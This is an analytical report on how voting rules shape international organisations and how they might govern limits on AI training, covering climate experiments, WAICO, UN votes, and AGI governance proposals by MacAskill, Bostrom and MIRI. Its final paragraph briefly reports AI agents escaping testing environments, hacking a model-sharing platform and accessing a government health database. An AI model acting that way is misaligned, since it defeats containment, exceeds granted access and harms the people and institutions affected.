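The assembly would choose the median of these preferred prices. Weitzman cites Kotchen's calculation of $51 for this median, compared with an efficient price of $40. In the simple model, $51 would still deliver 92% of the possible net benefit. But the estimates behind both prices are very uncertain. Weitzman notes that published figures for the efficient price range from less than $10 to more than $100, and that evidence on damage outside rich regions is sparse or missing.

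### Does a common commitment make people more generous?

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested the countervailing force on groups of four people in Munich. The four had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from a shared project. Each would have been better off investing nothing, whatever the others did, but all four gained if everyone invested. Before investing, they could join a negotiation, which took one of three forms. The table shows how much they then invested, as a percentage of the best amount for the group.

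| What people negotiated | Agreements enforced | Agreements not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own contribution | 45% | 34% |
| A list of contributions that all had to accept | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum contribution for everyone | 83% | 52% |

Schmidt and Ockenfels liken the Paris climate agreement to people negotiating their own contributions, and governments' attempts before the Kyoto Protocol to people negotiating a full list of everyone's contributions. People who negotiated a list reached agreement only 43% of the time, because each wanted the others to contribute more. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four people identical, equal contributions became the obvious choice, and negotiating a list worked as well as negotiating a common minimum.

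The experiment supports a common commitment, but it didn't test majority voting. Everyone who joined proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal became binding, so nobody had to contribute more than they proposed. This worked very well with four people. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that among 192 countries, the least willing one would prevent any cooperation, and they suggest starting with a smaller club of major economies. A median vote would also stop one reluctant country from holding back the rest, but nearly half the members would have to accept a higher price than they wanted.

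### Votes that bind only some players

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested a median vote in *Cooperating with the future*. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

When people decided individually, 68% of them took 10 units or fewer. But only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second group had survived the first, and by the fourth group no full pool was left. Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on an amount, and everyone took the median. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

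Voting worked partly because it needed fewer cooperative people. If 68% of people are cooperative, a random group of five will contain only cooperative people 15% of the time, but it will contain at least three 81% of the time. Voting also reassured people that nobody in their group could take advantage of them, and the share who chose 10 or fewer rose to 88%.

This success depended on goodwill. Later groups could not reward earlier ones, so purely selfish voters would have emptied the pool. A median vote restrains a selfish minority, but if the majority is selfish, it binds everyone to a selfish choice. Restraint also became less common when it meant giving up more. For every 10 units less that a group could safely take, a pool's chance of survival fell by about 15 percentage points.

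In another version, three of the five people voted and had to follow the result, while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations. Only 1.5% survived when the vote bound three people, compared with 84% when it bound all five. The researchers liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol. An assembly would have the same problem if the largest emitters stayed out, and so would a geoengineering assembly that could not stop one determined country. Weitzman suggests tariffs on imports from countries that refuse to adopt the carbon price.

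### When a few countries bear most of the cost

Even a binding vote can produce a very bad result if the costs are very uneven. Suppose a tonne of emissions again does $8 of damage to each of five countries with equal populations. For every $1 on the carbon price, four of the countries each cut 1 million tonnes and the fifth cuts 6 million. By Weitzman's formula, the four want a price of $80 and the fifth wants about $13, so the vote sets the price at $80, twice the efficient level. The four gain $3.2 billion each and the fifth loses $12.8 billion, so the group gains nothing overall.

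If countries had votes in proportion to their cuts, the fifth country could decide alone. It would set the price at $13, which would achieve 56% of the possible benefit. At the efficient price of $40, the five countries would gain $8 billion in total, but the fifth would lose $1.6 billion and have no reason to join unless the others compensated it.

Uneven damage matters less in this model. If all five countries make equal cuts but a tonne of emissions costs them $2, $3, $5, $10 and $20 respectively, the vote sets a price of $25, which is below the ideal $40 but still achieves 86% of the possible benefit.

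If countries vote on compensation as well as the price, they are choosing more than one number, and majority voting can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This can happen even with one number if some country prefers both extremes to the middle. A government might prefer either a strict limit or none at all to a weak one, because it thinks a weak limit would be costly without making anyone safer.

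Weitzman's models are about the climate, so we can't use them to predict what limit on AI training countries would choose. But they suggest a reason to be cautious about choosing one by majority vote. In the five-state example, A and B would give up most of the training, while C, D and E could vote for a very strict limit while giving up little themselves, unless they expected to benefit from the AI systems or from selling chips.

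## Do voting rules change what international organisations achieve?

Evidence about real international organisations comes from comparing organisations that chose different voting rules, or the same organisation before and after a rule change. Researchers can't change the voting rule and keep everything else the same, as they can in a laboratory.

### Which organisations choose which rule?

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the founding rules of 266 organisations set up between 1944 and 2005, about 80% of those founded after 1943. They recorded how each organisation's highest body made ordinary substantive decisions, and estimated how its subject and founders affected the choice between majority voting, unanimity and weighted votes. The table shows how much more likely a rule was when an organisation had a particular feature.

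| Feature | Rule it made more likely | Increase in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted votes | 76 |
| Regulates a commodity, such as oil | Weighted votes | 30 |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted votes | 8 |
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Other economic organisation | Unanimity | 36 |

The chance of unanimity also fell as the number of founders rose. For an organisation with none of these features, it was about 50% with five founders, 25% with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference.

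These patterns fit the idea that countries demand more protection when they have more to lose or when other members need them more. For example, Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, and the others accepted unanimity to secure its membership. But Blake and Payton recorded only one voting rule for each organisation, so their data reveal little about organisations with several.

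Posner and Sykes, as summarised by Forethought, explain the choice of voting rule by four factors: the effort of reaching decisions, how much members lose when outvoted, how much members differ, and how much they value the future. The first two come from Buchanan and Tullock. Posner and Sykes predict that similar, patient members will accept lower voting thresholds, and that organisations of rich states will too, because rich states tend to be more patient. The first prediction agrees with Maggi and Morelli's model, in which majority rule lasts only if members care enough about future votes. NATO and the OECD are prominent exceptions to the second, since their members are mostly rich but each has a veto.

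### Does majority voting produce more decisions?

The best comparative evidence comes from Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*. They counted the decisions made each year from 1980 to 2011 by the main bodies of 30 organisations, half of them global and half regional. Because the EU makes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, they compared each organisation's output with its own past. They measured each organisation's voting rules with a score that rises as members give up their vetoes.

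Organisations produced more in the long run when they relied more on majority voting. An increase in the majority-voting score from 0.12 (the top of the lowest quarter) to 0.37 (the bottom of the highest quarter) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in an index of long-term output. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.26, so the effect could be very small. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, from 2010 to 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting.

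In the short run, the level of majority voting had no significant effect on output. Extending it was associated with more decisions in organisations that already used it often, and fewer in those that had relied on consensus. Giving charities, companies and scientists more access to meetings was associated with higher output where majority voting was most extensive and lower output where it was least extensive. Sommerer and colleagues attribute this difference to the veto, which lets any single state block what these outsiders contribute.

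The main result is somewhat fragile, because it is statistically significant only if the analysis adjusts for both events that affected all organisations in the same year and lasting differences between organisations. The study also counts a routine resolution and a major commitment as one decision each, so an organisation that passed fifty routine resolutions would score higher than one that prevented a catastrophe with a single decision. It does not measure whether anyone complied. A survey of people who work at international organisations, which Forethought also summarises, comes a little closer to measuring results. Staff thought organisations that made decisions by consensus were worse at solving problems.

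Voting rules may also affect who benefits, which a count of decisions would not show. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) argues that when votes depend on contributions, large economies can steer an organisation's resources towards their preferred partners. It finds no evidence of such favouritism in more democratic institutions such as the UN.

### States choose rules to suit the problem

Suppose that, whatever their voting rule, ten organisations with easy subjects pass 80% of proposals and ten with hard subjects pass 20%. If eight of the easy ones and two of the hard ones use majority voting, organisations with majority voting will pass 68% of proposals on average and the rest 32%. Majority voting will seem to double the success rate although it has no effect.

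Real organisations do differ in this way. States favour unanimity for security, where agreement is hard to reach under any rule. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) argues that the range of subjects an organisation covers limits how far its members will give up their vetoes. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, founders are also more likely to write vetoes or exit clauses into a treaty when their power is very unequal, and they tend to treat one as a substitute for the other.

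Sommerer and colleagues reduce this problem by following the same organisations over time, but they can't remove it. Governments may extend majority voting just when they have decided to cooperate more, in which case they would have made more decisions anyway. More than two-thirds of the reforms in the data also changed something besides the voting rule. The evidence is therefore consistent with majority voting helping organisations to act, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if a body on a divisive subject adopted majority voting.

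### Consensus in the shadow of a vote

Many organisations that could vote seldom do, but the formal rule still matters because members can usually predict the result of a vote and negotiate with that result in mind. Payton calls this bargaining in the shadow of the vote. At the IMF, consensus on the board generally means that directors with enough votes to pass a proposal already support it, so the others gain nothing by forcing a vote. The Inter-American Development Bank also makes most decisions by consensus, and supporters have withdrawn loan proposals that would have lost a formal vote.

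When an organisation cannot settle a disagreement by vote, one country's objection can be decisive. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, France wanted political control of the campaign to stay outside NATO. Turkey, which belonged to NATO but not to the coalition doing the bombing, wanted NATO to take full control and blocked NATO's operational planning. A country of middling power could do this because NATO acts only by consensus.

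Powerful states can still get their way under consensus. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) found that the United States and the European Community had dominated the agenda of the world trade system, although members were formally equal and nearly always decided by consensus. Negotiating rounds began under rules that gave every country a say, but powerful states used their economic power to conclude them.

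A veto protects a weak country only if stronger countries can't change the consequences of using it. The clearest example came in the 1990s, at the end of the trade round that created the WTO. The United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement and joined a new one that countries had to accept as a whole, including its rules on intellectual property. Any country could still refuse, but instead of keeping the old arrangement, it would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

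### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The World Health Assembly can adopt a treaty with a two-thirds majority, but the treaty binds only countries that later accept it. Governments still spent three years seeking consensus on the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which covers preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines and other products. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes how Slovakia unexpectedly called for a vote in May 2025, after negotiators had settled the whole text. Slovakia's prime minister claimed that the agreement violated national sovereignty.

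The committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. Slovakia could force a vote but could not block the agreement. If every member had needed to vote in favour, the 11 abstentions would have defeated it.

The United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the final months of negotiation. Some observers thought its absence made the other countries more constructive. But an agreement is worth less if it was made possible by the absence of a major vaccine producer.

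Governments also left the hardest question to a later annex, which must set out how countries will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts this annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a finished text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They planned three more sessions between January and March and now aim to finish by the May 2027 Assembly.

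Countries where outbreaks begin can reasonably fear that they could share a pathogen quickly and then be unable to get the vaccine, because rich countries commandeered scarce vaccines during COVID-19. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make it very hard to hold companies to their obligation to share benefits. The African Group has proposed that states or regions keep control of samples and data. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* explains that a manufacturer would then need one agreement with a country or regional hub to get access and another with the WHO to share the benefits.

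Colombia has asked for votes on points where a majority already exists, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Talks Extended*, and some civil society groups support the idea. Developing countries might well reach two-thirds in the Assembly. But countries on either side could prevent the system from working by staying out, even though neither side has a formal veto. If the outvoted countries refused to ratify and were home to most of the manufacturers, the system would have few vaccines to share. If the annex suited only the manufacturers' countries, countries with outbreaks could stay out and keep their samples.

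Contracts could make a vote on a pathogen-sharing annex more useful. If a company had to promise a share of its vaccines before it received any pathogen samples, it would have a reason to sign even if its government had voted against the annex. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026) objects to any annex that obliges states to share pathogens but lets the users of those pathogens choose whether to join.

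Once the agreement is in force, each party will have one vote under the rules that WHO (2025) published with the text. The parties must first seek consensus on amendments, but three-quarters of those voting can adopt one as a last resort. An amendment takes effect after two-thirds of the parties accept it, and binds only those that do. For technical annexes, the parties may choose a stronger procedure that binds every party that does not object within six months. The budget and the rules of procedure need consensus, so a single party could hold up funding and much of the organisation's work, even though it could not block an amendment.

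### The plastics treaty

Governments agreed in 2022 to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution and hoped to finish by the end of 2024. Their draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if every effort at consensus failed. Saudi Arabia, India and several other countries objected. After long arguments in Paris in 2023, delegates recorded that they disagreed, so anyone who called for a vote would have started a second dispute about whether voting was allowed.

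Countries disagreed mainly about production. About 100 wanted the treaty to address how much new plastic the world makes, while major oil producers wanted it to concentrate on waste. Talks in Busan in December 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without a treaty. Countries elected a new chair at a one-day session in February 2026, after the previous chair resigned.

Plastics are made mostly from oil and gas, so a limit on production would threaten the income of countries that export those fuels. Small island states produce hardly any plastic but have to deal with waste that washes ashore. As with the carbon price, one country, one vote could let a majority impose a limit whose costs fell mainly on a few exporters. But requiring consensus lets the exporters block any limit, which leaves the islands with waste they cannot stop on their own.

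A vote would have let the willing countries adopt a treaty, but the oil producers could have stayed out of it. If countries with 60% of world plastic production ratified the treaty and cut their output by 20%, world production would fall by 12%. If producers elsewhere replaced half of that, it would fall by only 6%. The willing countries might still prefer this to nothing, and they could limit the increase in output elsewhere by restricting trade in plastics with countries outside the treaty.

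### Which voting rules does the public accept?

Governments may find it easier to accept losing a vote if their citizens consider the voting rule fair. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reports a survey experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Participants judged hypothetical versions of the UN that differed in nine respects, which made it possible to estimate how much each feature affected support.

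Many people in these countries wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority over member states, and to give control to bodies that represented citizens more directly. This suggests that voters may be less attached to national sovereignty than their governments are. But people's views also depended on whether a reform would increase or reduce their own country's influence. Allocating votes by population should therefore be easier to defend in India than in Spain, and allocating them by contribution easier to defend in the United States than in Argentina.

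However, survey respondents choosing between hypothetical institutions don't have to live with the consequences. Those who favour binding majority votes might feel differently after losing one that closed a factory or required them to share scarce vaccines.

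## How do existing and proposed AI bodies share out votes?

Countries vote on AI in the UN General Assembly, and since July 2026 a few dozen of them have been setting up a separate organisation in Shanghai. Both give every member one vote, and neither has put a binding limit on AI training. Researchers have also proposed bodies that would build advanced AI jointly or ban it, and most of these would give the leading developers much more control.

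### One vote each in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China proposed the organisation and will host it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members, of which 16 are from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The 37 do not include the United States or any member of the European Union.

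The legal scholar Magliveras describes the voting rules of WAICO's Council. The Council can take decisions only if a quorum of two-thirds of all members attends. Members must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Since two-thirds of two-thirds is four-ninths, about 44% of all members can be enough to pass a proposal. The table rounds up to whole countries and assumes that everyone who attends votes yes or no.

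| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum attends | Yes votes needed if everyone attends | No votes that block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but the correct figure is 14, because 13 out of 20 is only 65%. He also writes that one vote in favour could carry a decision in a three-member organisation, but one out of two is only half, so both members at such a meeting would have to agree.

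The minimum could be lower if some members abstain. The UN General Assembly treats countries that abstain as not voting. If WAICO's Council did the same, and 17 of 20 members present abstained, the other three could decide the matter by two votes to one.

No country can block a proposal alone once the Council moves to a vote. If all 38 members attend, the 13 African members have exactly enough votes to block one together. They could also block it by staying away, because the remaining 25 would be one short of a quorum. China would need 12 allies to block a proposal either way. But members must exhaust every effort at consensus before voting, which gives a single objector some power to delay, and they could disagree about when they had tried hard enough.

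WAICO's agreement takes effect once only three countries have ratified it. In November 2026, China became the first member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which puts the number of founding members at 38. The low threshold avoids the problem with the nuclear test ban treaty, which any one of 44 listed states can keep out of force by not ratifying it. But it could also let a very small group make choices for everyone who joins later. For example, the agreement leaves the financial regulations to the Council, where two votes could adopt them if there were only three members. Magliveras warns that an organisation this small would defeat its own purpose.

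### Why would China accept one vote?

Equal votes poorly match the members' stakes. Dominica, with about 70,000 people, has as many votes as China, with 1.4 billion, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. Of the members, China has the most to lose from a rule on how to train or sell advanced AI.

One explanation is that China doesn't expect to lose much by being outvoted. WAICO's functions are to match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, help members build their own capabilities, encourage open-source development, and align strategies, rules and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI. If members can't agree on a standard, each keeps its own rules, which suits a country that already has a large AI industry.

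China may also have influence beyond its vote. Members will pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and paying more brings no extra votes. But WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A country that hosts the headquarters and supplies many of the AI systems can shape what members adopt without winning a vote. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real choice of standards or end up adopting Chinese ones.

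The voting rule would matter more if WAICO began to issue binding rules. Magliveras thinks it could do so through principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. An outvoted member could leave, but it would have to give at least a year's notice and pay any contributions it owed. A year is a long time in AI development, so the notice period would constrain a developer that had agreed to be bound, but not the United States, which hasn't joined.

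### Two votes at the United Nations

In August 2025, the General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. When it appointed the panel's 40 members six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part.

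The United States objected to the UN's role in general. Its representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as AP (2026) reported. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member.

With a veto, the United States could have stopped the panel from starting work. Without one, it lost by 115 votes, but the defeat did it very little harm. The panel writes an annual report on existing research and can't tell any government what to do. Two of its 40 members are American and two are Chinese, all serving as individuals. Equal votes worked smoothly here partly because the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, had little at stake.

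Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. A unanimity rule would suit the panel badly, because it could let one scientist remove a warning that the other 39 thought justified.

Governments were much more divided in November 2026. Russia proposed a resolution that affirmed the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and dealt with support for the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, according to both EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions and Kommersant reports 42, but abstentions don't affect the result. The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in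 December.

Most of America's allies had voted for the panel in February, but in November the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan joined the United States in opposition. The EU argued that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Some of the 57 may therefore support a UN role in AI but reject this way of establishing it. The committee also held votes on 11 of the 12 other texts it approved that day, so the lack of consensus had little to do with AI.

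The choice of voting rule could have changed the November result. The 79 countries in favour were 58% of those voting, enough for a simple majority. The UN Charter requires two-thirds for certain important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, and lets the Assembly add categories by simple majority. A two-thirds majority against 57 opponents would have required 114 votes in favour, 35 more than Russia got.

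Weighting votes by population would have increased the margin, since Brazil, India and China voted in favour and have about three billion people between them. Weighting them by economic output would probably have reversed the result, since the United States and the European Union alone produce more than two-fifths of the world's output.

Like the February vote, this one does not bind the countries that lost. If the full Assembly adopts the resolution, it will be a recommendation, so American and European companies can still train any AI system their own laws allow.

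### An American majority

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a very different distribution of votes in January 2026. Under his plan, a group of countries would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding countries. Like Intelsat, the project would give the leading country a majority so that it has a reason to share control.

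The United States could pass or block any measure that needs only a simple majority by itself. The other members would have 48% of the votes but could not change the outcome.

The United States could still block a major decision alone, because the other members can't reach two-thirds without it. To pass one, it would need almost 15 percentage points from other members, or about 31% of the votes they hold. Enough founders would also have to agree. If there were ten founders, seven would have to agree, so the United States would have to persuade six others.

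The partners' main protection is that any four of the ten founders can block a major decision, however few votes they have. To block one through votes alone, the partners need more than a third of the total, which is about 70% of all the votes outside the United States.

The five-state body shows how much depends on which decisions count as major. Suppose A has 52% of the votes and the other four founders have 12% each.

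| Type of decision | What it needs | A's average benefit | Combined average benefit of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A | 6 | 0 |
| Major | A and three others | 1.9 | 2.4 |

If A could get 5 alone, it would join only if fewer than about a quarter of decisions were major. The other four would then share roughly 0.6 per vote between them. That is a very small reward for giving up an independent policy, so they would need another reason to join, such as a share of the profits or access to the finished system.

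This makes the definition of "major" as important as the 52%. If members could settle by simple majority whether a decision was major, the United States could decide that alone and avoid the higher threshold whenever it liked. The founders of the UN Security Council left a similar loophole when they claimed a veto over which questions were procedural. Intelsat's founders did better by listing the important kinds of decision in advance.

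The effect of a veto again depends on the default. If starting a training run is a major decision, the partners can block a dangerous one, but if stopping a run is a major decision, the United States can veto the stop. The United States might well refuse to join if a much smaller group could pause a run, because its partners could then interrupt the project it was leading.

A joint project could also fail to prevent a race outside it. If private companies or other countries may still train comparable systems, a vote to wait delays only the project. The founders would need to restrict rival training in their own countries, and they would still have no vote over what China did.

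### Influence through shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies, rather than a new international organisation, develop AGI, and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies, protect foreign shareholders' property from seizure, and strengthen corporate governance rules. Countries could add international agreements where feasible.

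Bostrom admits that the model is very imperfect, but argues that it is more inclusive, more practical and a better fit with the incentives of those involved than a national crash programme or a new intergovernmental project, especially if AGI is close. Investors can already buy shares and courts already enforce shareholders' rights, so a country can acquire a stake in the profits without waiting for others to sign a treaty.

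Anyone who controls more than half of a company's votes can usually elect its board and so control the company. When ownership is spread widely, nobody can do this alone unless some shares carry more votes than others, as in the many technology companies that have two classes of shares. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder then has 100 of every 190 votes, or 53%, and could always outvote foreign governments even if they bought the other 90% of the company.

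Shareholders normally vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's basic rules, and leave decisions about products to the managers. So unless a company changes its rules, a training run goes ahead if the managers want it and the law allows it. The host government can stop the run by law, which gives it something close to a veto. Other governments can only try to elect more cautious directors.

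Shares are also a poor measure of how much each holder could lose in an accident. A 1% stake in a $1 trillion company costs $10 billion, which is half a year's output for a country with a $20 billion economy. That country could lose far more in an accident than a wealthy investment fund could, but the fund would have many more votes. In an accident short of a global catastrophe, distant shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they may accept dangers that the people exposed to them would not.

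Bostrom's model is much more convincing as a way to share the gains than as a way to decide how much risk to take. A country that owns part of the leading company has less reason to start a rival project, which could make it easier to agree on safety rules elsewhere.

### Councils that guard a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants countries to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It believes building such a system with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In September 2025, it published a draft treaty that would create an International Superintelligence Agency to carry out the treaty and verify that countries complied.

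*Article III* of the draft gives the agency three organs: a Conference of all the parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Conference would set overall policy, oversee the budget and elect members of the Council. The Council would have 15 seats, including places for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This resembles the Security Council's membership, but a permanent seat gives a country a veto only if the voting rule grants one. The table shows how different rules would work in a council of this size where every member casts one vote, yes or no.

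| Rule | Yes votes needed | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 members |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 members |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 4 members |
| The Security Council's rule | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member |
| Unanimity | 15 | 1 member |

The five permanent members together couldn't block a measure under a two-thirds rule, because the other ten members would have just enough votes to pass it, but any four permanent members could block one under a three-quarters rule.

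The Council would also control some of what reached the Conference. The Conference would adopt and revise the treaty's annexes on the Council's recommendation, and would consider compliance matters that the Council reported. So a group that could block Council decisions could prevent a change to an annex even if every other country in the Conference wanted it.

This would be most harmful if the accused country or its allies could stop the Council from reporting a violation. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy ruled out a veto over punishment for the same reason. The Council could instead report every serious accusation unless a large majority voted against it, much as the chemical weapons treaty does with challenge inspections.

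A high threshold is much less worrying when a country wants to relax the ban, because deadlock leaves the ban in place. This is the main advantage of MIRI's approach over a body that has to agree on each limit. Someone who thinks going ahead would probably cause extinction would see a long delay as the smaller mistake, but a government that thinks the risk is small would see the same rule as a way of blocking progress.

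Another objection is that the permanent seats go to the victors of the Second World War. Britain, France and Russia are therefore guaranteed a place, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, would have to win an election.

MIRI's second draft, from November 2025, more closely reflects the current distribution of AI capabilities. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the only two council members at first. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Because the two countries don't trust each other, it relies heavily on verification, including tracking AI chips. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

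When the council has two members with equal votes, any rule that requires more than half of the votes gives each member a veto. Once a third country joins, any two members have a majority and can outvote the other. The United States and China would therefore have a reason to keep other countries off the council or to insist on vetoes that they keep when it expands. Countries that expect a seat later should find out which of these the founders intend before accepting the ban.

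### The same limit under each design

Suppose again that C, D and E want a limit on AI training and A and B oppose it. In the joint project, A has 52% of the votes and the others have 12% each. In the company, the states' shares match their contributions in the earlier example: 35% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C, 12% for D and 3% for E. Under MIRI's drafts, the limit is already in force and A and B want to lift it. The table assumes that the council can lift the limit, that all five states sit on the first council, and that it decides by simple majority.

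| Design | Who can pass a measure alone | Who can block one alone | If nothing passes | Result in the five-state example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | No one | No one, once members vote | National rules apply | Limit fails with 3 votes of the 4 it needs |
| UN General Assembly | No one | No one | National rules apply | Limit passes 3–2 but binds no one |
| MacAskill, ordinary decisions | United States | United States | The project's existing policy continues | Limit fails, 36% to 64% |
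| MacAskill, major decisions | No one | United States | The project's existing policy continues | Limit fails |
| Bostrom | A holder of over half the voting shares | The same holder | Managers decide, within the law | Limit fails, 45% to 55% |
| MIRI, September 2025 | No one | Depends on the voting rule | The ban continues | Limit stays, because only 2 of 5 want to lift it |
| MIRI, November 2025 | No one | United States or China, while they are the only members | The ban continues | A and B lift the limit together |

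The council of two does badly in this example because it protects other countries only when the two developers disagree. If A and B both want to go ahead, C, D and E can't stop them because they have no vote.

If B comes to fear an accident and supports the limit, only A opposes it. The limit now passes under WAICO's rule by four votes to one, and among the company's shareholders by 65% to 35%. It stays in force under both of MIRI's drafts. Only MacAskill's joint project still rejects it, because A has 52% of the votes.

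Attendance can matter as much as the voting rule. Under WAICO's rule, a body of five needs four members for a quorum. If A and B both oppose the limit but only A stays away, three votes out of four are enough to pass it. If B also stays away, the other three can't decide anything because they lack a quorum.

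## Which countries should hold weight or a veto over advanced AI?

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's ambassador accused unnamed major powers of seeking digital hegemony. Russia wanted each country to set its own controls, with a consensus-based dialogue between governments, while France wanted common rules under the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting (2026).

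Two days earlier, 22 leaders had endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norway's prime minister and Finland's president initiated. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Call isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its signatories at launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The 20 countries whose leaders signed have about 6% of the world's people, though the president of the European Commission also signed. The Call remains open to others.

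The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further in July by saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Berker, 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). But every country could have a seat under any of the voting rules discussed so far, and the Call doesn't mention votes. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| | One vote per country | Votes by population | Votes by AI computing power |
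|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 75% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 15% |
| All other countries | 99% | 79% | 10% |

The last column comes from a dataset of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI compiled in March 2025. It covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and many countries have built data centres since, so it is only a rough guide to the position in late 2026.

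### The United States and China

President Trump told reporters in November that the United States was leading in AI, that China was second and that no other country was close. He added that "whoever wins SI wins", abbreviating superintelligence, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Both countries have strong outside options because they can keep training AI systems without joining any agreement.

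The best argument for giving the two countries extra weight is that they have much to gain or lose from limits on training, on top of the danger that everyone shares. The argument for a veto is that a limit on frontier training does little if either country ignores it, and neither is likely to accept a limit that its rival could impose with the help of other states.

An objection to both arguments is that four-fifths of the world's people live outside the two developer countries, which would be voting on how much danger to impose on them. This danger already crosses borders. In July 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI escaped from their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

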